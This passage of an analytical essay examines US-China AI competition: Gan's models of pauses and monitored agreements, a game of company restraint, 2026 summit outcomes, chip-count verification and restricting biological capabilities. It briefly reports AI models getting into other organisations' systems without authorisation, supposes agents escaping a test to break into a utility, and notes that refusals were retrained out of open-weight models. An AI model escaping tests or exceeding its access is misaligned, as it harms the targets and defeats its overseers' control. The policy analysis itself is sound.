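The second term is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the frontier, which lets the follower close a fixed fraction δ of the gap each month. Once the leader stops, diffusion shrinks along with the gap, so the follower has to close the last part almost entirely through its own research.

The table shows this for a follower that starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. It uses Gan's simplified version, in which the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, and sets the initial gap at 100.

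| Months since the leader stopped | Gap left | Closed per month by own research | Closed per month by diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

At its initial speed of 16.7 a month, the follower would have closed the gap in six months. It takes twice as long because most of that speed came from copying. In general, the catch-up time is

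ln(1 + u) / δ

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. Here u is 3.9 and δ is 0.133.

In the full version, where compute grows and better models speed up research, the follower closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month by diffusion, which supplies 81 percent of its initial progress. Nobody has measured that share. Gan calculated how much diffusion would be needed for a follower six months behind to catch up in 12 months, and both of those figures are forecasters' judgements from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. In the simplified version, the same catch-up time implies a diffusion share of 94 percent if the lag is four months but 58 percent if it is eight, and estimates of the real lag in 2026 cover the whole range from four to eight months.

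### What a leader can buy on its own

In Gan's model, danger comes from using an AI system of a given capability and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later capability level to 36 percent of what it would have been. During a pause, the leader can also move the computing power it normally uses for capability research into safety research.

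The probability of a catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race and 29 percent if the leader pauses for 12 months at the start. With that pause, the follower catches up just as the leader starts again.

The year-long pause delays the most capable AI by only about five months. In the model, compute doubles every six months whether or not anyone uses it, so the leader restarts with four times as much. By Gan's equations, it then needs about 11 months to get there instead of 18. The pause helps because the leader has the safety knowledge before the most dangerous part. Three quarters of the danger lies in the second half of the scale, which takes only about three months at full speed.

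A leader could also slow down without stopping. It keeps its lead permanently if it advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the calibrated model, that takes less than 1 percent of the leader's compute, compared with the usual 50 percent. Slowing to this pace extends the 18 months to 47. But the follower, which learns about safety only half as fast, comes very close to the frontier. The probability of catastrophe is 67 percent even if the leader uses a quarter of its compute for safety, so the longer delay improves safety less than the 12-month pause does.

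These results depend heavily on what happens after the leader finishes. Gan's main calculation assumes that the danger from both countries ends when the first one reaches the top of the scale, for example because it uses its AI to intervene. If the follower also continues to the top, the probability of catastrophe is 94 percent with the 12-month pause and 99 percent without it. A pause by the leader alone therefore reduces the risk only slightly unless the leader can afterwards make the follower safe too.

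### When slowing down at home raises the risk

Some rules that make the leader's own AI safer make the world less safe if a rival keeps racing. Gan compares several:

| What the leader does while the follower races | Catastrophe if the first arrival ends the danger | Catastrophe if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and works on safety | 29% | 94% |
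| Puts 5% of compute into capability and 25% into safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Uses only older models for research | 87% | 97% |
| Keeps its monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

With no rival, the last two rules would reduce the leader's risk from 75 percent to 68 and 65 percent, respectively. But both slow the leader mostly near the top of the scale, where AI is most dangerous. The follower catches up there, so the world has two developers with very dangerous models instead of one. A limit on the share of compute spreads the delay over the whole scale.

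Amodei's waiting period works like the rule about older models, because it stops a company from using its newest model to build the next one. A 14-day wait would presumably have a small effect in either direction, but a wait of 60 to 90 days late in the process might have a larger one. The comparison favours doing most of the waiting early, or getting the rival to wait too, but it does not apply to a rule that binds all the serious competitors.

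The leader can also gain time to slow down by holding back the follower. Halving the diffusion rate raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, because the follower copies less of the gap each month and depends more on its own slow research. If the leader uses the extra months for a longer pause, the probability of catastrophe falls from 29 to 18 percent. Cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter instead raises the catch-up time to 13.5 months. Gan treats better protection of algorithms as a way to slow diffusion and chip controls as a way to slow the follower's research, but does not account for the downsides of either.

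### Why an agreement has a time limit

If both countries pause for 12 months, the probability of catastrophe is 27 percent, only slightly lower than the 29 percent when the leader pauses alone. But an agreement allows a longer pause without the follower overtaking. A joint pause of 24 months reduces the probability to 7 percent, and one of 36 months reduces it to 2.3 percent, again assuming that the first arrival ends the danger.

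Either country might secretly break out. Gan gives each country these payoffs, before the cost of monitoring:

| Outcome for one country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances in secret and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race. Inspectors may discover a breakout in time for the other country to restart its own programme, which leaves both with 1.0. The amount of monitoring, m, is the average number of discoveries inspectors would make per month during a breakout. It has to satisfy two conditions.

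1. *It must deter.* With these payoffs, a 32 percent chance of timely discovery is enough, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5, the payoff for keeping to the agreement. If discovery is useful for w months after the breakout begins, this requires m to be at least 0.383/w.
2. *Both countries must be willing to pay for it.* Each gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, and monitoring costs each of them 27 × m. So m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056.

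Both conditions hold only if w is at least 6.9 months. When the follower breaks out, w is its catch-up time minus the time the leader takes to restart. The catch-up time falls during the pause even if neither country cheats, because both keep installing chips. A breakout in the second year starts from the same capability as one in the first, but with more compute available.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Monitoring needed to deter it |
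|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

The catch-up time reaches 6.9 months in month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring is still possible, but it costs more than the agreement is worth to either country. Benchmarks would not reveal this problem, because the capability gap has not changed.

Several changes to the terms move the date:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
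|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |

Matched safety research makes the joint pause safer, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile. At half the monitoring cost, the length of the pause sets the limit. The pause in Gan's example lasts 36 months, and by month 31.8 too little time remains for a breakout to succeed before the leader restarts on schedule. The pause in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an American-Chinese agreement, would last five years.

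Growing compute limits how long the pause can last, so an agreement that also limited new chips would make it last longer. The pause is also vulnerable because monitoring works by making a breakout not worth the risk, and a government that attempts one anyway will probably succeed. With the minimum level of monitoring, a breakout succeeds 68 percent of the time. With the most monitoring both countries would pay for, the chance is still 51 percent at the start of the pause.

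### Followers that depend less on the leader

Diffusion narrows the lead while the leader is advancing, but a follower that depends on diffusion takes longer to catch up once the leader stops. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up if 81 percent of its initial progress comes from diffusion. If diffusion supplies only 41 percent and the follower's own research supplies the rest, it needs 7.6 months, and the agreement can hold only until month 2.5. A follower with the same lag that has the leader's compute and copies nothing needs 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and no agreement is possible unless monitoring gets cheaper, though at half the cost one could at least begin.

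If the countries are equal in capability too, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. The outcome then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a lead of six months of full-speed progress is decisive, no agreement works at the example's monitoring cost. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of such progress, an agreement can last until month 12.4.

China is probably less dependent on the leader than the follower in the main example, whose own research is only as productive as if it had 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. National estimates give the United States seven to nine times China's compute, so China has at least 11 percent as much. In Gan's model, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so China's own research would run at about a third of the American speed, compared with 13 percent in the main example. Its catch-up time would then be 7.6 to 9.1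 months, and an agreement would end between months 2.5 and 8. This calculation is rough because no Chinese developer has the whole country's compute, and efficiency differs, but it suggests that 12 months may be too generous.

It also complicates the case for restricting distillation. Less copying gives the leader more time if the follower's own research stays the same, as Gan assumes. But if the restrictions push Chinese companies to develop their own methods, those companies could end up with the same lag and a shorter catch-up time.

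### How firm the dates are

Gan presents the dates as illustrations. The 18-month climb and the leader's 75 percent risk without a rival also come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and writes that no evidence guides two inputs to the payoffs, how much a country values survival and how much it values strategic control. Inspectors in the model never raise false alarms.

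Small changes in the example's assumptions have large effects on when the agreement ends. If a race would leave the leader with 55 percent of the control instead of half, the follower has less to gain from cooperating, and the agreement ends in month 10.8. The example also assumes that discovering a breakout by the leader always takes 12 months. If that time also shrinks as compute grows, the agreement can end in month 12.4.

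The game uses lower probabilities of catastrophe than the rest of the model. When Gan puts those higher probabilities into the game, a race is so dangerous at first that a country would rather let a cheater get ahead than resume racing. Its threat to respond is therefore not believable, and the agreement can work only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the threat is believable from the beginning, but cooperation brings so little benefit that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

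Being overtaken during the pause need not be a strategic defeat in the calibrated model, although Gan treats it as one. A follower that breaks out at the start overtakes the waiting leader, but then has nobody left to copy. The leader restarts in month 36 with much more compute and still reaches the top first, in month 39.6. Breaking out benefits the follower only if being ahead for a while is valuable in itself. The direction of Gan's result holds under all these changes, because a paused country has less and less time to respond as long as compute grows.

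### When slowing down pays without an agreement

Gan's countries need a deal because each would otherwise race. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking companies would hold back without one. In their game, each company chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. D is the distance by which the more capable company is ahead of safety. The *hazard*, or the rate at which a disaster could strike, is

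λ(D) = 0 if D ≤ 0

λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D) if D > 0

In this model, there is no danger as long as AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, the hazard can jump by λ₀, and φ(D) can add to it as the distance D past that point grows, though each further step adds less. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Until then, a company's profits rise with its own capability at a rate α and fall with its rival's at a rate β.

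The outcome is easiest to see if the hazard is the same at any distance beyond safety. This example uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5, the companies can't sustain lasting restraint. The extra growth from racing is worth more than the risk, even when both race.
- If it is between 0.5 and (1 − g)α = 1, both mutual racing and mutual pacing are stable. Each company would rather that both paced. But against a rival that will race anyway, slowing down sacrifices a company's own growth without preventing the rival's, so racing is the better reply.
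- If it is above 1, mutual racing is no longer stable. The leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

The middle case, which resembles the stag hunt between countries, also shows when it is worth giving up a lead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader has a small head start and slows to the speed of safety research, while the follower races to catch up. If the follower then slows down too, both stay safe permanently. If the follower keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and its payoff is 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it would have got by racing from the start.

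If AI is already too far ahead of safety research, the leader keeps racing even in the equilibrium that otherwise leads to restraint, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. When safety research is faster, a much smaller risk is enough to make companies hold back. With g = 0.9, the two thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

The companies in this game care only about their own profits. A disaster would hurt many other people, so society would want the companies to slow down at lower levels of risk than they would choose. The game also leaves out diffusion, and the leader can't speed up safety research by spending more on it. In Gan's model, that speedup is the main benefit of a pause. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

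### Why hidden models weaken restraint

The analysis so far assumes that companies see each other's progress immediately. In practice, developers use new models internally before releasing them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay L before a new model becomes public and starts to affect profits and risk. A company that stops pacing can race unnoticed for that long and build a lead of L × (1 − g). Its rival will respond by racing too, but can't undo that lead.

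Restraint fails at a low hazard even without a delay, and survives any delay if the hazard is high enough. In between, it survives only if the delay is below a limit. With the numbers above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, their formula gives a limit about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Secrecy therefore does the most harm where the companies are only just willing to hold back.

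This gives a company a selfish reason to admit outside evaluators. If the evaluators can report on its internal models, its rivals no longer have to suspect that it is secretly racing ahead, and it can expect them to keep pacing. Karpf's objection applies here too, because the reports help only if rivals trust them, and rivals could easily dismiss evaluators who depend on the company they watch. Evaluators inside American companies could shorten the delay among those companies. They could shorten it between the United States and China only if each government could see the reports and had good reason to believe them.

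## What the United States and China can agree on and verify

By the end of 2026 the United States and China had agreed to tell each other about serious AI incidents. According to the United States, they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither had agreed to slow its AI development or let the other check what it was building.

### The incident channel

Xi Jinping visited Washington for three days in September 2026, and each government then published its own account of the results. The American one is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both:

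| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

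President Trump calls AI in general "super intelligence". The White House said he and President Xi had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text keeps the ordinary term for AI. The difference matters little for a hotline, but in a treaty limiting superintelligence, the two sides would have to settle whether they meant all AI or only systems far beyond human ability.

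The channel could be useful when AI does something its developer did not intend. Suppose an American company's agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese electricity company's computers. Beijing would have trouble telling the accident from an attack, and a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. Anthropic alone has reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

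But the agreed wording does not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. A government may also withhold a report that would reveal what a secret model can do. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability last.

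In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plan contained no commitment to slow development, as the same outlet's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes. The dialogue was due to meet that month but was still being set up when he spoke.

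### What Shenzhen added

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they both wanted at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation meant to suppress the technology. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (edited by Xiong, 2026).

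Bessent described a more specific understanding the next day, in an interview covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second version would not rule out autonomous drones in a skirmish. The Chinese account mentions human control in general but no military agreement.

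In 2024 Xi and President Biden had already affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding would go further if both governments read it the same way. But it would be very hard to check, because the need for a person to approve a strike can depend on a software setting that an operator can change in minutes.

### An accord that binds companies

Between the two summits, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord says that developers of frontier models should have four layers of control:

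1. They monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep the models from getting into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

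The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dario Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks took it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

No Chinese company signed the accord, and no government took on an obligation. Auditors who inspect American laboratories for their boards have no duty, for now, to tell the Chinese government anything. The accord could still help with a later agreement between states, because those auditors would already know how to inspect laboratories if a treaty required it.

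Neither the accord nor the understandings with China limit how much compute a developer uses, how capable its models become, or whether it uses one model to build the next. Bessent had warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as Gonzalez (2026) reports in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. A government that believes this will want strong evidence that its rival is complying before accepting a limit.

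### Two proposals for a deeper agreement

Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would use compute declarations, chip counts, data-centre audits and transparent research to check compliance with its five-year pause.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction by default if anyone builds it soon, wants a longer stop. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that countries first build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier AI development everywhere. Countries would later use it for a halt that could last decades. They argue that even people who are less worried should want the switch, since it would also help against terrorism and other threats to national security.

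MIRI has since drafted treaty articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The articles would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what outsiders estimate GPT-4 took in 2022. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The articles would also ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the limits harder to check.

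Both proposals begin with chips, because a leading model needs many thousands of them and few companies can make them. The reasoning is that inspectors do not have to monitor every programmer if the chips are under control.

### Counting chips

Each country would declare its data centres and the number and serial numbers of the AI chips in each. Inspectors would visit and need to check only a random sample of the listed chips. If a site declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 elsewhere, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99^300).

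Undeclared chips are a much bigger problem. Inspectors can compare the declared total with factory output and sales, but even a small discrepancy leaves a lot of computing power unexplained. If a country should have five million H100-class chips and the records are off by 2 percent, 100,000 chips are unaccounted for. An H100 manages roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, so those chips could perform 10^26 operations in a month, a hundred times MIRI's limit.

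A hidden cluster of that size would draw about 140 megawatts, and satellite images or electricity records would probably reveal it. Twenty sites of 7 megawatts each would look more like ordinary data centres. Training one model across many sites is slower and more awkward, but a government determined to cheat might accept that.

Export controls make the count harder. A Chinese company with smuggled Nvidia chips would have to admit that it got them illegally, so an agreement might need an amnesty. China is also making more of its own chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they can buy with a licence, as China tried to build its own supply. American officials can learn from Nvidia how many chips it has sold, but they would need access to Chinese factories to count the chips made there.

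Chinese companies also rent computing power in other countries. The American restrictions of 16 November cover some of those data centres, and an agreement would have to cover them too, with their host governments' consent.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

A count shows what a country could train, and an audit is supposed to show what it is training. Yonadav Shavit described one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

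1. Every chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model in its memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
2. The developer keeps records of each training run.
3. Inspectors choose some snapshots, and the developer has to show which declared run produced them. The inspectors can repeat a few of the steps on a computer they trust.

A developer that had secretly trained a model would have snapshots it could not explain. The method depends on the chips keeping accurate records, but their owner has them in its own building for years and could tamper with them. Inspectors would also have to check for tampering, and older chips might need new software or hardware.

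It is also getting harder to say what counts as training. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does when serving customers. An agreement that lets companies serve customers but not train models would have to distinguish these activities. A model that is allowed to serve customers may also be doing AI research, and inspectors could tell what it was working on only by reading the questions and answers, which would include ordinary users' private data.

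Audits also have to be frequent, because the largest training runs take three to four months and a cheat could start and finish one between annual visits. The longer a pause lasts, the less time inspectors have to discover a breakout.

### Why limits on compute wear out

MIRI's exemption for small clusters makes sense at first. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so nobody could do much with them in secret. But training becomes more efficient. At Dotterrer's estimate of a threefold saving each year, the same model gets within reach of those 16 chips quite soon:

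| Years since the limit was set | Operations needed for the same model | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 10 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 3 weeks |

To keep the original protection, the treaty would have to lower its limits every year. By the third year, even one unregistered H100 would exceed the limit. If efficiency research kept cutting the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, the total reduction over the five years of Plan A's pause would be 243-fold, so a fixed limit on compute would hardly amount to a pause.

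A fixed limit therefore works only if efficiency research slows too. It probably would slow somewhat, since researchers need chips to test their ideas, and MIRI's proposed ban on dangerous research is meant to slow it further. But research is the hardest activity to inspect, because a small group can do it without a building that satellites can see. Interviews with staff, resident observers and protection for whistleblowers would help, but each would be less effective if the government can punish researchers for talking.

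Plan A's transparent research would reduce the fear of a secret breakthrough, but how much it helps depends on who can see the research. If laboratories publish everything, each gain in algorithmic efficiency also lets hidden chips do more, including those held by countries and criminals outside the agreement. If only the two governments see it, the leader still gives away its advantage in algorithms, and the follower needs less time to catch up if the agreement fails.

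### Why proving compliance can be dangerous

Countries could save enormous sums by agreeing not to arm against each other, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle is monitoring. A country must reveal enough to prove it is complying, but what it reveals can also help an enemy attack it. Agreement is possible only if some level of transparency is enough to prove compliance but too little to help an attacker, and often no such level exists.

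One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. United Nations inspectors were looking for banned weapons, which Iraq might have hidden at sites belonging to the security services that protected Saddam Hussein. American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on those services, and in December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed some of the services' buildings. Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons by then, but proving it would have meant exposing the regime to people who wanted to overthrow it.

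For AI, the problem is mildest with large data centres. Their locations are mostly known, so an inspector who counts chips there reveals little that satellite images have not. But a visit can also show where the power and cooling come in and how the site connects to its network. A saboteur would want this information, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect great powers to threaten each other's AI projects with sabotage.

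Inspecting models and training methods is much riskier. An inspector who understands a new training method can take it home, unlike a missile. Inspections to verify American compliance could therefore spread American techniques to China faster than distillation does. China would face the same kind of risk in any area where its own methods were better, and it might also have to reveal weaknesses it would rather conceal.

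A sealed computer in the developer's building could reduce the exposure. It would check the records and send out only a pass or fail result, so no foreign inspector would see the weights. Both sides would need to examine the hardware, perhaps using units picked at random from a larger batch, because the developer would worry that the device leaks secrets and the inspectors would worry that the developer had tampered with it. Researchers can work on this before there is a treaty, and they should test it before a crisis.

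Deterrence through sabotage, the alternative to inspection, also has a transparency problem. Barnett and Scher note that it requires laboratories secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but insecure enough for foreign governments to see their progress and interfere. Agreed inspections would at least let a laboratory improve its security without alarming its rivals.

Coe and Vaynman's theory fits what the two governments have agreed to so far. They could easily accept an incident channel because it reveals only what each side chooses to report. Counting chips at known sites would be the natural next step, and auditing models would come much later, if at all.

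### Chinese views of the controls

China officially favours cooperation on AI safety. Xi asked for it in Shenzhen, and Chinese officials agreed to the September dialogue on nearly the same terms as the Americans. Chinese scholars are more critical of what the United States does alongside the talks.

*US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* argues that Washington's concern has shifted from AI's risks to competition, and that slowing rivals now matters to it almost as much as staying ahead. Its author, Xiao, is vice-dean of Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance. She points out that the legal status of distillation is unclear and that American companies have used similar methods on one another. In her view, treating so much of AI as a security matter makes cooperation harder just as talks on military AI and infrastructure become more urgent.

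Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) more bluntly accuses Washington of using security to exclude competitors. It also alleges a double standard, noting that the American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and at first did not say so. The comparison is imperfect because Moonshot had released Kimi's weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic forbids using Claude's answers to train competing models. But the essay is useful evidence of how the restrictions look from Shanghai. It predicts that they will push Chinese developers towards their own chips, data and methods.

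Neither text proposes capping AI capabilities or allowing foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres, and both call for fewer barriers to technology. Anyone negotiating a pause would therefore have to persuade China to accept limits and to trust that the United States would keep to them.

China's commerce ministry also proposed AI export controls on 16 October. They would cover 23 technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft applies to running restricted models abroad but still lets foreigners use them through websites and apps. It exempts technology that is already public, and the ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Exporters have to register in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of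 Chinese AI* (2026).

These controls would give Beijing a legal way to stop a Chinese company from sending a dangerous model abroad, which it would need if it promised in an agreement to do so. But they could also hinder an agreement, because showing a restricted system to American inspectors might itself count as an export. Both countries' laws would probably need an exception for inspections.

### Whether a lead helps to get a deal

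Anthropic expects talks to go best when America is far ahead. A simple example shows how a lead affects bargaining. Suppose winning the race is worth 1 to either country and losing is worth 0. A race has a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, which is worth 0 to both. An agreement avoids enough of the danger to be worth 0.8 in total, which the countries can divide however they like.

| Follower's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe | Value of racing to the leader | Value of racing to the follower | Most the follower could get from a deal |
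|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

The last column shows what remains of the 0.8 after the leader has received as much as it could expect from racing. Both countries can gain from a deal in every row. A larger lead lets the leader claim more of that gain, though it does not create it. America might keep more of its chips, for example, or face looser limits. A lead therefore provides leverage, and it also gives negotiators time.

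The same numbers show why the follower might not wait. Suppose its chance of winning is 30 percent today but will be 10 percent next year. Racing at full speed or trying to sabotage the leader now is worth 0.21 to the follower, while the best deal it can hope for next year is worth only 0.17. A good deal today would be better than either, but the follower would have to trust the leader not to demand new terms once it is further ahead.

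So a growing lead is a reason for the leader to negotiate early and make its promises hard to break. It is unclear how much China fears falling behind. Xiao thinks the gap is narrowing and that American anxiety about this is driving the restrictions. If Chinese leaders agree with her, they have less reason to act in desperation, but also less reason to accept unequal terms.

Amodei thinks talks and export controls can go together. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he welcomed the incident channel as a step in that direction. The Shenzhen meeting gives his view some support, because Trump and Xi discussed guardrails even though the Commerce Department had tightened its chip restrictions three days earlier. However, analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new restrictions were among the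 things that could strain the détente.

The evidence is weak because the Shenzhen understandings required so little. China did not have to open a data centre or give up a model. It may be able to discuss a hotline with the United States despite US restrictions on its chip supply, but find it much harder to let American inspectors count the chips it still has.

America could also relax its chip controls as part of a deal, selling China better chips on condition that they stay in declared sites that inspectors can visit. China would get chips it cannot easily make, and inspections would give America a reliable count of some of China's computing power. But the extra chips would speed up China's research, so America would give up part of its lead for better information. The offer also becomes less valuable to China as it makes more of its own chips, and the few orders for the H200 suggest that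 Beijing may already prefer to do without American ones.

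## Restricting specific dangerous capabilities instead of keeping a general lead

Capability nonproliferation starts with a harm that a government badly wants to prevent, such as a terrorist group causing a pandemic. The government identifies which AI ability would make that harm much easier, such as guiding a novice through work that normally takes a trained virologist. It then tries to block that ability at one or more points between the training data and the laboratory, and lets other AI capabilities spread. If a foreign company released a model that matched the best American one at coding, law and mathematics but contained little information about dangerous viruses, capability nonproliferation would have worked even though a policy of keeping a general lead would have failed.

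The two policies also exclude different groups. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They don't expect to keep it from China, and would rather see the great powers compete over chip production and drones than over sole possession of capable AI. China has no reason to help America preserve a lead, but it does have a reason to keep terrorists from using AI to learn how to make bioweapons, since an engineered virus could spread to China. Agreeing on which states are pariahs would be harder, because North Korea, which the United States would obviously want to include, is a Chinese ally.

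Restricting a dangerous capability only works if developers can separate it from useful ones. This is fairly promising in biology, because some of the danger lies in specialised facts that most users never need. It is harder in cybersecurity, because finding a security hole takes the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or to break in. Coding and cyber ability can still diverge by accident, as with Kimi K3, which was much closer to the frontier in coding than in cyber tests. AI research is probably the hardest case, because a model that is good at it is a very capable model in general. Most work on capability nonproliferation therefore concerns biology.

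### Where a developer or government can block an ability

The controls differ in how they hold up when a rival distils the model, and when somebody publishes its weights:

| Control | If a rival distils the model | If the weights become public |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the weights from theft | No help, since distillation needs only answers | Nothing left to protect |
| Giving access only to vetted users | Keeps restricted answers out of the copy | Lost |
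| Refusals and filters on answers | Keeps refused answers out, but the copy may not refuse | Users can remove them |
| Removing hazardous data before training | The model has little hazardous knowledge to pass on | Largely survives, with gaps |
| Restricting biological datasets | Holds if the model never had the data | Holds if the model never had the data |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Unaffected | Unaffected |

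Protecting a model's weights comes first because they contain all its abilities. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, describes them as a file of several terabytes that gives a thief those abilities without the research team, the months of work or the training bill. Distillation lets a follower speed up or skip parts of its own training, but it cannot copy a whole model. General abilities can therefore spread through distillation without a particular narrow one, provided the follower never sees answers that demonstrate the narrow ability and does not develop it independently.

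Vetted access means that a company checks users' identities before letting them use a sensitive capability. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse the right biology questions, proposes three tiers of access. Developers would remove the most hazardous material from the training data and have models refuse to discuss it with anyone except researchers testing whether the removal worked. Verified scientists whose institutions supervise them could use the next tier. Everything else would be open to all. Other fields already verify users through their institutions, but nobody has done so systematically for AI and biosecurity.

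Developers train models to refuse some requests, and use separate programs called filters to check questions and answers. Both work reasonably well while the model stays on its developer's computers. They also get in the way of legitimate users, and Toner notes that companies have to balance preventing misuse against ease of use. Neither helps much once the weights are public, because users can leave out the filter and retrain the model to stop refusing. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, people have already used such retraining to recover hazardous information about pandemic agents from open-weight models.

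Some biological models cannot refuse requests because they are trained on genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text and cannot detect what the user intends. The review concludes that most of the protection must come from controls outside these models, such as limits on who may use them and what data they are trained on.

### Removing hazardous knowledge before training

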